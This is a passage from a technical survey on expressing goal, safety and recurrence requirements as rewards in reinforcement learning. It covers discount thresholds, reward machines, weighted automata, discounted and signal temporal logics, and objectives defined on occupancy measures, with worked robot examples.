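If the designer knows the transition probabilities, some discount factor γ below 1 is always high enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which every policy with the best discounted return also has the best limit average. This threshold exists because the discounted value of each deterministic stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such functions are either identical or cross finitely often. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

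If arrival earns a reward of 1, a policy's value approaches its probability of arriving as γ approaches 1. Every optimal policy therefore maximises that probability when γ is above the threshold.

Discounting then breaks ties in favour of speed. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks with a time limit and a single reward of 1 for success. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs take L steps on average, its value is

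p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

plus an error of order (1 − γ)². When γ is close enough to 1, p determines the ranking and L matters only between policies with equal p. Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models, where each step adds a piece of text and success means a correct final answer. On mathematics problems, models trained with discounting gave substantially shorter responses and were as accurate as models trained without it.

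The threshold can be extremely close to 1 even when no single event is unlikely. Suppose the robot must climb a ladder of 20 rungs, where each attempt at a rung succeeds with probability ½ and a failure drops it to the bottom. The robot reaches the top with probability 1, but needs about 2.1 million attempts on average. To rank the ladder above a hatch that works half the time, γ must exceed about 0.9999995. Each extra rung roughly halves the allowed gap between γ and 1.

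Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) found similar growth for the Blackwell threshold itself in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They report that 1/(1 − γ) may have to be of order 2^(n/3) in an environment with n states.

Planning algorithms can handle discount factors this close to 1, because 0.9999995 takes only a few digits to write down. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain polynomial-time algorithms this way. Learning is harder because, for some methods, the number of samples grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999995 multiplies that number by about eight trillion.

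A learner also lacks the information to calculate a safe value of γ. The bounds of Allamigeon and colleagues require rewards to be whole numbers and transition probabilities to be fractions with a known common denominator. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because even the tiny environment with the door and the hatch can need a γ arbitrarily close to 1.

### Total reward

Total reward exactly expresses the objective of reaching a goal. The machine gives 1 on the first arrival and 0 at every other step, so each run has a total of 1 or 0, and the expected total is the probability of arriving. The door now has an expected total of 1 and the hatch 0.2. For safety, the machine gives −1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step, so the expected total is minus the probability of a violation. In both cases, ranking policies by expected total gives the same order as ranking them by their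 probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

Total reward does not penalize delay, so a robot that waits a million steps before trying the door has the same value as one that tries it at once. This can mislead an algorithm that looks one step ahead, because waiting one more step always appears as good as moving, yet a robot that waits forever receives no reward.

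When the objective is recurrence, such as making deliveries forever, a reward of 1 per delivery gives an infinite expected total to every policy with any chance of success. A policy with a 1% chance therefore gets the same total as one that is certain to succeed. Rewarding only the first n deliveries keeps the total finite, but then the reward expresses only a preference for making up to n deliveries.

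No other machine that reads only labels solves this problem if its rewards always add up to a finite total. Such a machine has finitely many reward amounts, so in every run the rewards must be 0 from some step onwards. The robot can wait until the machine would give no further rewards without a delivery, deliver once, and repeat this forever. This run contains infinitely many deliveries, but its rewards also become 0 from some step onwards. A run in which the robot stops delivering after that step therefore has the same total. If an environment offers only these two runs, both are optimal, although only the first satisfies the requirement.

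### Ending the run at random

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) got round this by changing the environment as well as the reward. They reduced every ω-regular objective to reaching a goal. For recurrence, each delivery sends the run to a new final state with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run that would contain infinitely many deliveries reaches this state with probability 1, so the learner can maximise the probability of reaching it.

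This goal gives the learner little feedback, because the final state usually comes late. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore give a reward of 1 for every delivery until the run ends. The expected total equals the probability of reaching the final state divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The expected total also equals the expected return in the original environment if the first delivery earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ² and so on. This return is discounted only when the robot earns a reward, so long waits between deliveries do not reduce it.

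The method also gives credit to robots that eventually stop. Suppose that in fast mode the robot breaks down permanently with probability 0.001 after each delivery. In careful mode it has a 50% chance of failing to start, but once started it delivers forever. Fast mode satisfies the requirement with probability 0, because a breakdown is certain to happen eventually. With ζ = 0.99, however, a robot in fast mode reaches the final state with probability

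0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91,

against 0.5 in careful mode. The correct ranking requires ζ to exceed about 0.999, and rarer breakdowns require a still higher value.

Every MDP has a threshold above which all values of ζ work, but the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, however, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only such policies reach the final state with probability 1.

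Other reductions have the same weakness. Alur and colleagues describe one by Alper Kamil Bozkurt and others that uses two discount factors and is correct only when both are high enough. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that its method works if the rewards are small enough and the discount factor is high enough, but it proves only that suitable values exist. Practitioners who use the reduction of Hahn and colleagues usually pick a large default value of ζ, which is not guaranteed to work in a new environment.

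### Long-run averages

Limit averages avoid the problem of delay because no finite part of a run affects them. For reaching the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step from arrival onwards, so the average is 1 if the robot ever arrives, however late, and 0 otherwise. For safety, the machine gives 1 on every step before the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues show that in both cases the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the requirement.

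Recurrence is a problem for average reward because an event can happen infinitely often even though the share of steps on which it happens tends to 0. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and delivers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By step 2²⁰, which is more than a million steps, it has made 21 deliveries. Its average reward is then about 0.00002, and it tends to 0 as the robot continues.

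Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use the same effect to satisfy two goals that seem to conflict. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends cleaning and must also return to the dock infinitely often. If it cleans for longer and longer between returns, it meets the requirement and its long-run average is still 1. This takes unlimited memory, because the robot must remember how long the next stretch should be. If it instead always cleans for k steps and each return takes two steps, its average is k/(k + 2), or 0.98 for k = 98.

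Average reward can also misrank policies that need little memory. Suppose a robot heading for a nearby depot has a 90% chance of reaching it and delivering at every step from then on, and otherwise gets stuck. The robot is certain to reach a distant depot if it heads there, but can deliver only once every 100 steps. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the average reward is 0.9 for the nearby depot and 0.01 for the distant one, so the nearby depot ranks higher, even though the probability of delivering forever is 0.9 for the nearby depot and 1 for the distant one.

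Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only labels fails in some environment of this kind. To be correct in simple environments, a machine must give each of its loops with a delivery at every step a higher average reward than any loop with no deliveries. The machine has finitely many simple loops, so the difference is at least some fixed positive amount. A run can repeat a loop with no deliveries many times, make one delivery, return to the start of the loop and continue this way forever. This run contains infinitely many deliveries, but its average can be as close as we like to that of the loop. A gamble that leads to constant deliveries with probability close to 1 then has a higher expected average than rare deliveries that are certain to continue.

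### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

A memoryless reward can fail with limit averages even when the designer knows every transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. From home, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it returns home. A car that makes one visit and then stays at home forever has the same limit average as one that never leaves, because both receive the same reward at every step once the first car is back home. So if the correct policy is optimal, never leaving is optimal too.

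A memoryless reward still fails here with discounting. With either discounted or average rewards, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary, and such a policy either never leaves home or visits the station again and again.

A reward machine with three states solves the problem by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 on every step in the one-visit state and 0 on every other step. The average reward is then 1 if the car makes exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

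Memory is also necessary for some requirements that no finite part of a run can affect. The same paper gives a recurrence requirement that no memoryless limit-average reward expresses for all transition probabilities. Its counterexample again compares a risky route to constant success with a slow but certain one.

### Rewarding a fixed routine

The paper's main theorem is that every ω-regular objective has an optimality-preserving translation to a reward machine with limit averages. The construction starts by pairing each environment state with a state of an automaton for the objective. An end component is a set of these pairs, with certain permitted actions in each. By taking only permitted actions, the robot can stay in the set forever and get from any pair to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in one end component and takes all its permitted actions infinitely often.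 That end component alone determines whether the run satisfies the objective.

Giving a reward of 1 for each step in an end component that satisfies the objective can reward a policy that violates it, because a large end component may contain a smaller one that doesn't satisfy the objective. Suppose a robot must visit the office infinitely often, and from the hall it can either wait or go to the office and back. The hall and office together form an end component that satisfies the objective, but the robot could wait in the hall forever and still earn an average reward of 1.

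The machine therefore selects one action for each pair, so that a robot following these actions satisfies the objective. In the example, the machine selects going to the office when the robot is in the hall. The robot earns 1 per step while it follows the selected actions, and 0 forever after it deviates.

Selecting these actions requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition that has occurred and works out the end components from that record. In that case, a deviation stops the rewards only until a new transition occurs, since the new transition may change the end components. There are finitely many possible transitions, so the record eventually stops changing. With probability 1, it then contains every possible outcome of the actions that the robot keeps taking,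 so an end component that the robot never leaves is a real one.

The average reward of a policy is never higher than its probability of satisfying the objective, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. So every policy with the best average is optimal for the objective, and a policy within ε of the best average is within ε of the best probability. The converse fails because a robot that keeps returning to the office forever but sometimes waits in the hall satisfies the objective and can still have an average of 0. The translation therefore preserves optimality but not the ordering of policies.

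If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine is exponentially large. With five environment states, three actions and two automaton states, there are up to 150 transitions to record, so the machine can have more than 10⁴⁵ states. A program can still run the machine by storing 150 bits and calculating the end components when necessary. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

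This theorem is compatible with the negative result of Alur and colleagues because the two concern different machines. Theirs reads only labels and has to work in every environment. The new machine also reads states and actions, and the designer builds it for one set of states, actions and labels. It can therefore reward the robot on every step of the long trip from the distant depot, since each step belongs to the selected routine. A machine that reads only labels can't distinguish this trip from the behavior of a robot that has stopped delivering. But the designer needs a new machine for each building.

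Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from safety to discounted rewards guarantees that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, even if the translation can also modify the environment one step at a time. This is because safety objectives are sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities, which also rules out PAC guarantees for them. Limit-average rewards are sensitive in the same way, so they can represent safety more faithfully, but they have no PAC guarantee either.

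### Environments where no mistake is permanent

A much smaller machine is enough in a communicating environment, where the robot can always get from any state to any other. Such an environment has no gambles that leave the robot stuck, like the hatch and the nearby depot, so a reward of 1 per delivery correctly expresses recurrence. If endless delivery is possible, the best average reward is positive and the same from every starting state. A policy with some chance of stopping deliveries for good would have a lower average.

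Kazemi and colleagues extend this idea to absolute liveness properties, which remain true if we add any finite beginning to the trace. These include both recurrence and persistence. For a persistence property, such as eventually staying at the dock for good, the automaton may move too early to a state that allows no further departures from the dock. The reward machine therefore allows a reset to the automaton's starting state, at a penalty. If the penalty is too small, a robot could keep resetting and still have a high average reward.

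The size of this penalty is another unknown parameter. Kazemi and colleagues' proof uses a penalty above 1/f, where f is a lower bound on how often resets occur under any stationary policy that keeps resetting. If f is 1/1,000, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

Their guarantee also covers only policies that depend on the current environment and automaton states. A robot with unlimited memory could stay at the dock for one step, leave and reset, stay for two steps, and so on. The penalties become so rare that its average reward equals that of staying forever, even though it always leaves again. The larger machine for general ω-regular objectives avoids this problem because it restarts the rewards only when a new transition occurs, which can happen only finitely often.

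In experiments, Kazemi and colleagues' method reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including where earlier methods failed. So it is a reasonable choice for a robot that can always recover from its mistakes, but it doesn't help with the requirement never to collide.

### Finding an optimal policy in the limit

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses discounting again to learn limit averages. In round k, its algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the failures have stopped, the discount factor has passed the Blackwell threshold and the errors are small enough, every round outputs a policy with the best average. The algorithm doesn't need the threshold as an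 input, but it also can't detect when the discount factor has passed it.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar guarantee for reaching a goal, without rewards or discount factors. A lower bound on the transition probabilities makes PAC learning possible, so in stage k their algorithm guesses that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then estimates the environment from simulated runs and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

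After finitely many stages, the guess is low enough to be true. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a positive gap separates the best value from the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

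The algorithm also has to account for the fact that delay is not penalized. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the probability of success from each state, with the upper estimate starting at 1. If two useless rooms lead to each other, each room's upper estimate can stay at 1 because the other's does. The algorithm therefore merges such a loop into a single state, whose value depends on whether the loop contains the goal and where its exits lead.

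The earlier theorem guarantees that the algorithm's policies are exactly optimal from some round onwards, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the algorithm as guaranteeing only that the policies' values approach the optimum. Their new contribution is to relate the round from which the policies are optimal to properties of the environment, and to implement the method.

With five states, three actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 0.01, the resulting bound guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁷² between the best and next-best values, and the algorithm reaches that accuracy at stage 240. In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the success rate of the learned policy settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the dining philosophers scheduling problem, the upper and lower estimates began to converge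 only around stage 16.

These results suggest that the worst case is rare, but they don't test the guarantee directly. The implementation makes practical adjustments to the algorithm in the proof, and on at least one benchmark the best possible probability of success is 0, so every policy is optimal. In a new environment, a user also can't tell whether a success rate that has stopped changing is the best achievable.

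## Temporal logics and automata that return numbers

An LTL formula is either true or false on each trace, while a reward machine assigns the trace a sequence of rewards that a discounted sum or an average turns into one number. Several formalisms lie between the two. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) defines a quantitative language as a function that assigns a real number to every trace. An ordinary set of traces is the special case in which the number is always 0 or 1.

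A weighted automaton computes such a function. It is a finite automaton with a number, called a weight, on each transition and a rule for combining the weights along a run. On finite traces, the rule may take the sum, the maximum or the last weight. On infinite traces, it may take the discounted sum, the long-run average, the largest weight, or the largest weight that occurs infinitely often. If all weights are 0 or 1, taking the last weight gives ordinary finite automata, and taking the largest weight that occurs infinitely often gives Büchi automata.

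Reward machines that output numbers are deterministic weighted automata. A nondeterministic weighted automaton may have several runs on the same trace, and the trace's value is the highest value of any run. Nondeterminism adds expressive power. Suppose a robot delivers either a parcel or a letter at every step, and the designer wants it to specialise, so the score is the long-run share of parcels or of letters, whichever is larger. A nondeterministic automaton can compute this score by guessing at the start which item to count.

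No reward machine with limit averages computes this score. An endless run of parcels must score 1 whatever came before, so every loop the machine can make on parcels alone has an average of 1. The same holds for letters. If the robot alternates between very long blocks of parcels and equally long blocks of letters, the machine spends almost all its time in such loops and gives an average close to 1, although the correct score is ½.

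### Comparing two weighted automata

A designer who revises a reward machine may want to know whether the new version ever gives a trace more reward than the old one. If both use the same discount factor, a program can run them side by side, subtract the old reward from the new one at each step, and find the trace with the largest discounted difference. For long-run averages, the program looks for a reachable loop on which the average difference is positive. Nondeterministic automata are harder to compare because the program has to check the best run of one against every run of the other.

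| How the weights combine | Two deterministic automata | Two nondeterministic automata |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, or largest that occurs infinitely often | Decidable | Decidable |
| Sum, on finite traces | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Long-run average | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Discounted sum, same γ, on infinite traces | Decidable | Open, but decidable if 1/γ is a whole number |

Chatterjee and colleagues report that the first nondeterministic case is PSPACE-complete. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) reports the undecidability result for sums. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) reports that even equivalence is undecidable for long-run averages.

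Given a discount factor, two numbers and a target t, the target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of those numbers has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always do this. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) prove in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* that if none can, then no algorithm can compare nondeterministic discounted-sum automata on infinite traces either.

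When γ is at least ½, the puzzle is easy because every total between the smallest and the largest is achievable. But restricting when rewards can occur makes it hard again. If the robot can earn a reward only at every 69th step, a discount factor of 0.99 per step becomes 0.99⁶⁹ per opportunity, which is just below ½.

The difficulty is in tracking the gap between the target and the discounted sum so far. If the remaining rewards must have a discounted sum of g to close this gap, and the next reward is a, then the rewards after it must have a discounted sum of (g − a)/γ. With γ = ½ and whole-number rewards, the denominator of g never grows, so only finitely many values of g are small enough to reach. With γ = 0.9, each step multiplies by 10/9, and the denominator can grow without limit. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) report in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* that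 finite automata can test a discounted sum against every rational threshold only if 1/γ is a whole number. A reward machine with γ = 0.9 therefore needs only finite memory to output its rewards, but checking whether their discounted sum has reached some threshold can take unlimited memory.

Boker and Hefetz showed in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) that comparing two automata with different discount factors is also decidable when 1/γ is a whole number for each. Their *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) showed that comparison becomes undecidable if a single automaton can mix several such factors.

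The problem is easier when runs are random. In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) compute the probability that a random run of a finite Markov chain has a discounted sum of exactly t, for any rational discount factor. The runs that hit the target but pass through infinitely many different gaps have a total probability of 0, so a finite automaton can handle the rest.

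### "Deliver soon" in three graded logics

A designer can also keep the syntax of temporal logic but let a formula take any value from 0 to 1. Usually, "and" takes the minimum of its operands' values, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" maps a value x to 1 − x.

Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, use a version of LTL in which the designer can add quality functions that combine or scale the values of formulas. In their example, a system should grant each request immediately and keep the grant for a second step. A weighted average gives the first step weight ⅔ and the second ⅓, so an immediate grant that lasts one step has value ⅔, and a grant that comes one step late has value ⅓. "Always" takes the lowest value over the trace, so one late grant lowers the value of an otherwise perfect trace to ⅓.

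A formula with quality functions can take only finitely many values. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) bounds their number by 2ⁿ for a formula of length n on finite traces. Almagor and Kupferman can therefore build one ordinary automaton for each value and look for the controller with the highest expected value. This takes doubly exponential time, as synthesis for plain LTL does.

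Discounted LTL has infinitely many values. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, add an "until" operator with a discounting function η, which decreases strictly towards 0. The value of φ U_η ψ is the largest value, over all waiting times i, of

min{η(i) · (value of ψ after i steps), η(j) · (value of φ after j steps) for every j < i}.

For "eventually", φ is simply *true*, so a first delivery after n steps of waiting has value η(n).

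Michael Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017. Its operators expire with a fixed probability at each step. "Eventually deliver" succeeds if a delivery comes before the operator expires, and "always safe" succeeds if the system stays safe until then.

Suppose robot A delivers on the third step and never again, and robot B delivers on the sixth step and every step after that. The quality function below assigns the full score to a delivery within three steps and half that score to any later one. The discounting function is 0.9ⁿ, and the operators of geometric LTL expire with probability 0.1 per step.

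| Formalism | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LTL, "eventually deliver" | 1 | 1 |
| LTL with the quality function | 1 | 0.5 |
| Discounted LTL | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Geometric LTL, probability of success | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Reward of 1 per delivery, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| Reward of 1 per delivery, long-run average | 0 | 1 |

The graded logics rank robot A above robot B, and the rewards reverse that order, because a discounted "eventually" counts only the best delivery while rewards add up over all deliveries. The quality function drops sharply after the third step and is constant from then on, so a delivery on the fourth step is worth as much as one on the millionth.

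Discounted and geometric LTL agree here because each step multiplies the value by 0.9 in both. They can differ when formulas are combined. If a parcel and a letter both arrive on the sixth step, "eventually parcel and eventually letter" has value 0.59 in discounted LTL, which takes the minimum of the two values. In geometric LTL it has probability 0.59², about 0.35, if the two operators expire independently. Nested operators such as "always eventually deliver" are more troublesome in geometric LTL, because a designer has to know whether the inner operator gets a new expiry time at every step. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) object in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that geometric LTL has no clear meaning for nested operators.

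A program can check whether every run of a finite system reaches a given value in discounted LTL, even though formulas can take infinitely many values. With a threshold of ½ and η(n) = 0.9ⁿ, a first delivery after the seventh step is too late to reach it, so the checker can treat all later steps alike. For exponential discounting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL.

### One discount factor or several

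Alur and colleagues studied discounted LTL in MDPs, with exponential discounting on every temporal operator. They found that an optimal policy may need unlimited memory if the formula uses more than one discount factor.

Their counterexample fits a robot that queues for a charger, charges for as long as it likes, and then goes to the office for good. The queue lasts a random number of steps k. The formula combines "charge early and for long" with "reach the office soon". If the robot charges for m steps, the formula's value is

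min{λ₁ᵏ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), λ₂ᵏ⁺ᵐ}, where λ₁ < λ₂.

More charging raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best m makes them nearly equal. A longer queue shrinks the first number faster than the second, so the robot has to charge for longer to restore the balance. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, it should charge for 7 steps after a queue of 1, for 13 steps after a queue of 10, and for 23 steps after a queue of 20. The robot must remember how long it queued, and the queue has no maximum length.

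A policy with finite memory can still come as close to the optimum as the designer wants, because distant steps hardly affect the value. For the same reason, discounted LTL has a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee, unlike plain LTL. The algorithm cuts each run off after T steps and remembers every label so far. If the largest discount factor is 0.9, keeping the cut-off error to at most 0.01 takes 44 steps. Even with a single proposition, there are about 18 trillion label histories of that length, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but does not give a practical method. Alur and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy when the transition probabilities are known.

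If every operator has the same discount factor λ, the formula compiles into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every trace. For "eventually deliver", the machine gives a reward of 0 at each step before the first delivery and 1 − λ at every step from then on. With λ = 0.9 and a delivery on the third step, the return is 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.81. Replacing each reward c with (1 − λ) − c gives a machine for the formula's negation.

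"Or" is harder because the machine has to return the larger of two values, and which one is larger can depend on later rewards. It can run the machines for both parts and track the gap between their returns. For general reward machines, the number of possible gaps can be infinite when 1/λ is not a whole number. The machines in this construction avoid the problem because all transitions within a loop carry the same reward, either 0 or 1 − λ. While both machines stay in loops, either their returns stay equal or the gap soon becomes too large for later rewards to reverse.

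With one discount factor, a reward machine can therefore express everything that discounted LTL can. Discounted LTL is shorter to write, and because it discounts, a risky quick route can score higher than a slow certain one.

### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued measurements such as distance or speed, and its operators can carry time limits. An STL formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the measurements satisfy the formula by some margin and negative if they violate it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the standard rules for calculating the score. The score of "distance > 0.5" is the distance minus 0.5. "And" and "always" take the minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. If a robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the shelves and its closest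 approach is 0.7 metres, the score is 0.2.

This score depends on the closest approach so far, so it is not a Markov reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep the reward machine and use STL formulas as its events, so a transition can occur when a robustness score passes a chosen threshold. Since the rest of the run is unknown, their monitor computes an interval that must contain the final score. They recommend formulas about short periods, for which that interval is informative.

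In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate the whole formula into an automaton with clocks. The learner's memory is a list of automaton locations with their clock readings. This memory makes the rewards Markovian, but clock readings are real numbers, so the result is not a finite reward machine in the earlier sense. In simulations, their method learned faster and satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than methods that use robustness as the reward.

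They maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, because a policy that often violates it can still have high expected robustness. Suppose one route always clears the limit by 0.1 metres, while another clears it by 1 metre in 40% of runs and breaks it by 0.1 metres in the rest. The second route breaks the limit in most runs, yet its expected robustness is 0.34, compared with 0.1 for the first.

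### Quantitative safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness also applies to quantitative properties, which assign a value to each trace. Boker and colleagues define both in terms of claims that a trace's value is at least v. A property is safe if, whenever such a claim is false, some finite beginning of the trace rules it out. A property is live if every trace with less than the maximum value has some false claim of this kind that no finite beginning rules out. When the only values are 0 and 1, these definitions reduce to the usual ones.

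The shortest wait between a request and a delivery is a safety property, because once the robot has responded within four steps, the shortest wait can no longer be five or more. The longest wait is co-safe, which means that for every false claim that the value is *at most* v, some finite beginning of the run rules the claim out. No finite beginning rules out any claim about the average wait, since later waits can always outweigh earlier ones.

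Discounted sums are both safe and co-safe, because a long enough prefix determines the total to any desired accuracy. Their yes-or-no counterparts are the finitary objectives, whose outcome is always known after some fixed number of steps.

Every quantitative property is the minimum of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose the value of a robot's run is the long-run share of steps with a delivery, or 0 if the robot ever collides. The safety part is the best value still possible, which is 1 until a collision and 0 afterwards. The liveness part is the delivery rate with collisions ignored. Algorithms can find this split for the common kinds of weighted automata. They can also decide whether an automaton with long-run averages defines a safety property, even though no algorithm can decide whether two such automata are equivalent. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata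 with QuAK* (2025) describes a tool for such checks.

### Choices that grades force on the designer

Grades are most useful when a requirement can't be met in full or can be met in better and worse ways, since plain LTL doesn't distinguish degrees of failure or success. But grades can also hide a mistake in a formula. In plain LTL, no trace satisfies "always stay at the dock and eventually leave it", and a tool can report the contradiction. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 69 steps gets a value of about 0.5 for the same formula, which looks like partial success.

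The designer also has to choose how to combine grades. Under the minimum, a robot with 0.5 for both speed and care scores the same as one with 0.5 for speed and 1 for care. An average would distinguish them, but Almagor and colleagues proved that adding averages to discounted LTL makes some problems undecidable. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) notes that threshold checking is one of them. In STL the minimum also depends on units. If a formula limits both distance and battery charge, changing metres to centimetres can change which margin determines the score.

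A designer must also choose whether to maximize the worst-case value or the expected value. Almagor and Kupferman describe a car whose battery can be replaced only at charging stations, which appear at random. Replacing it at step t of a 100-step journey has value t/100, since early replacement is wasteful, and missing every station has value 0. If each step has a 10% chance of being a station, a car that stops at the first one is sure of at least 0.01 and gets about 0.1 on average. A car that waits until step 50 averages nearly 0.6, but in about one journey in 200 it finds no station after that and gets 0.

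*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) criticises quality functions and discounting because designers must supply the functions themselves. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) instead builds five grades into the logic. For "never collide", the grades correspond to a robot that is free of collisions always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. The designer doesn't have to choose any numbers, but can't state that a thousand collisions are worse than one, because a robot that eventually stops colliding gets the same grade either way.

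## Objectives on the distribution of outcomes

Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logics usually score a policy by the expected value of a function of a single run. Suppose a robot flips a fair coin at the start to choose between plan A and plan B. The value of this policy is the average of the values of A and B, so it can never be higher than both. This limit holds for every function of a single run, so extra memory does not remove it.

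Sometimes a designer wants the robot to choose between two plans by flipping a coin. Suppose the robot has one parcel per run, and two customers want it. Plan A always serves the first customer, and plan B always serves the second. To be fair, the designer wants to maximize the smaller of the two customers' expected deliveries.

| Policy | First customer expects | Second customer expects | Smaller of the two |
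|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin flip is the only optimal policy here. If a policy's value is the expected value of some function of runs, the coin flip can be optimal only if both plans are optimal too. Skalse and Abate note that, for the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

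The designer has to average over runs before taking the minimum. Taking the smaller number of deliveries in each run and then averaging gives every policy a score of 0, because each run has only one parcel. Only a function applied to the expected return can favour the coin flip, so Subramani and colleagues treat it as a different formalism from a function applied to each run's return.

### Sorting objectives by the effect of a coin flip

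A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each transition, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that the achievable points in a finite environment form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, and a coin flip between two plans lies halfway between their points. A Markov reward is a linear function on this solid, so its highest value always occurs at some corner. In the fairness example, the solid is a line segment from plan A to plan B, and the designer's objective is highest in the middle.

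Other objectives respond to a coin flip in different ways.

| Objective | Coin flip between two plans |
|---|---|
| Expected return, or probability that a formula holds | Always the average of the two |
| Expected square root of the return | Always the average of the two |
| Smaller of two expected services | Can beat both |
| Most deliveries with at most a 10% chance of collision | Can beat both |
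| Expected return plus a bonus for random actions | Can beat both |
| Success with probability at least 0.5, more is no better | Can tie with the better plan |
| Expected return minus a penalty for variance | Can be worse than both |
| Average return in the worst 10% of runs | Can be worse than both |
| Larger of two expected services | Can be worse than both |

For the collision limit, suppose one plan makes one delivery with no risk and another makes three with a 20% chance of collision. The second plan breaks the limit, but choosing between them by coin flip averages two deliveries with a 10% chance of collision. For the variance penalty, suppose one plan always delivers four parcels and another always delivers ten. Neither has any variance, but choosing between them by coin flip gives a variance of 9, and if the penalty is large enough, this is worse than either plan alone.

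Subramani and colleagues use the probability threshold to show that some policy orderings cannot be expressed as the expected value of any function of runs. Suppose an environment has one successful run and one failed run, and a policy succeeds with probability p. The designer is indifferent between p = 0.5 and p = 1 because both meet the threshold. An expected value is linear in p, so if these two policies tie, all policies tie, including one that always fails. This matters less if the designer needs only an optimal policy. Maximising the probability of success meets the threshold whenever any policy does, although it may waste effort exceeding it.

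Subramani and colleagues also prove that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same distribution over runs. The occupancy measure of a stationary policy therefore determines everything in the table except bonuses for random choices in states the robot never reaches. This no longer holds when policies have memory. In the two-lamp example, one robot could flip a coin once and always set the lamps alike, while another flips a coin once and always sets them differently. Each lamp is on in half the runs, so the occupancy measures are the same, but only the second robot keeps exactly one lamp on.

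### When one reward can replace several

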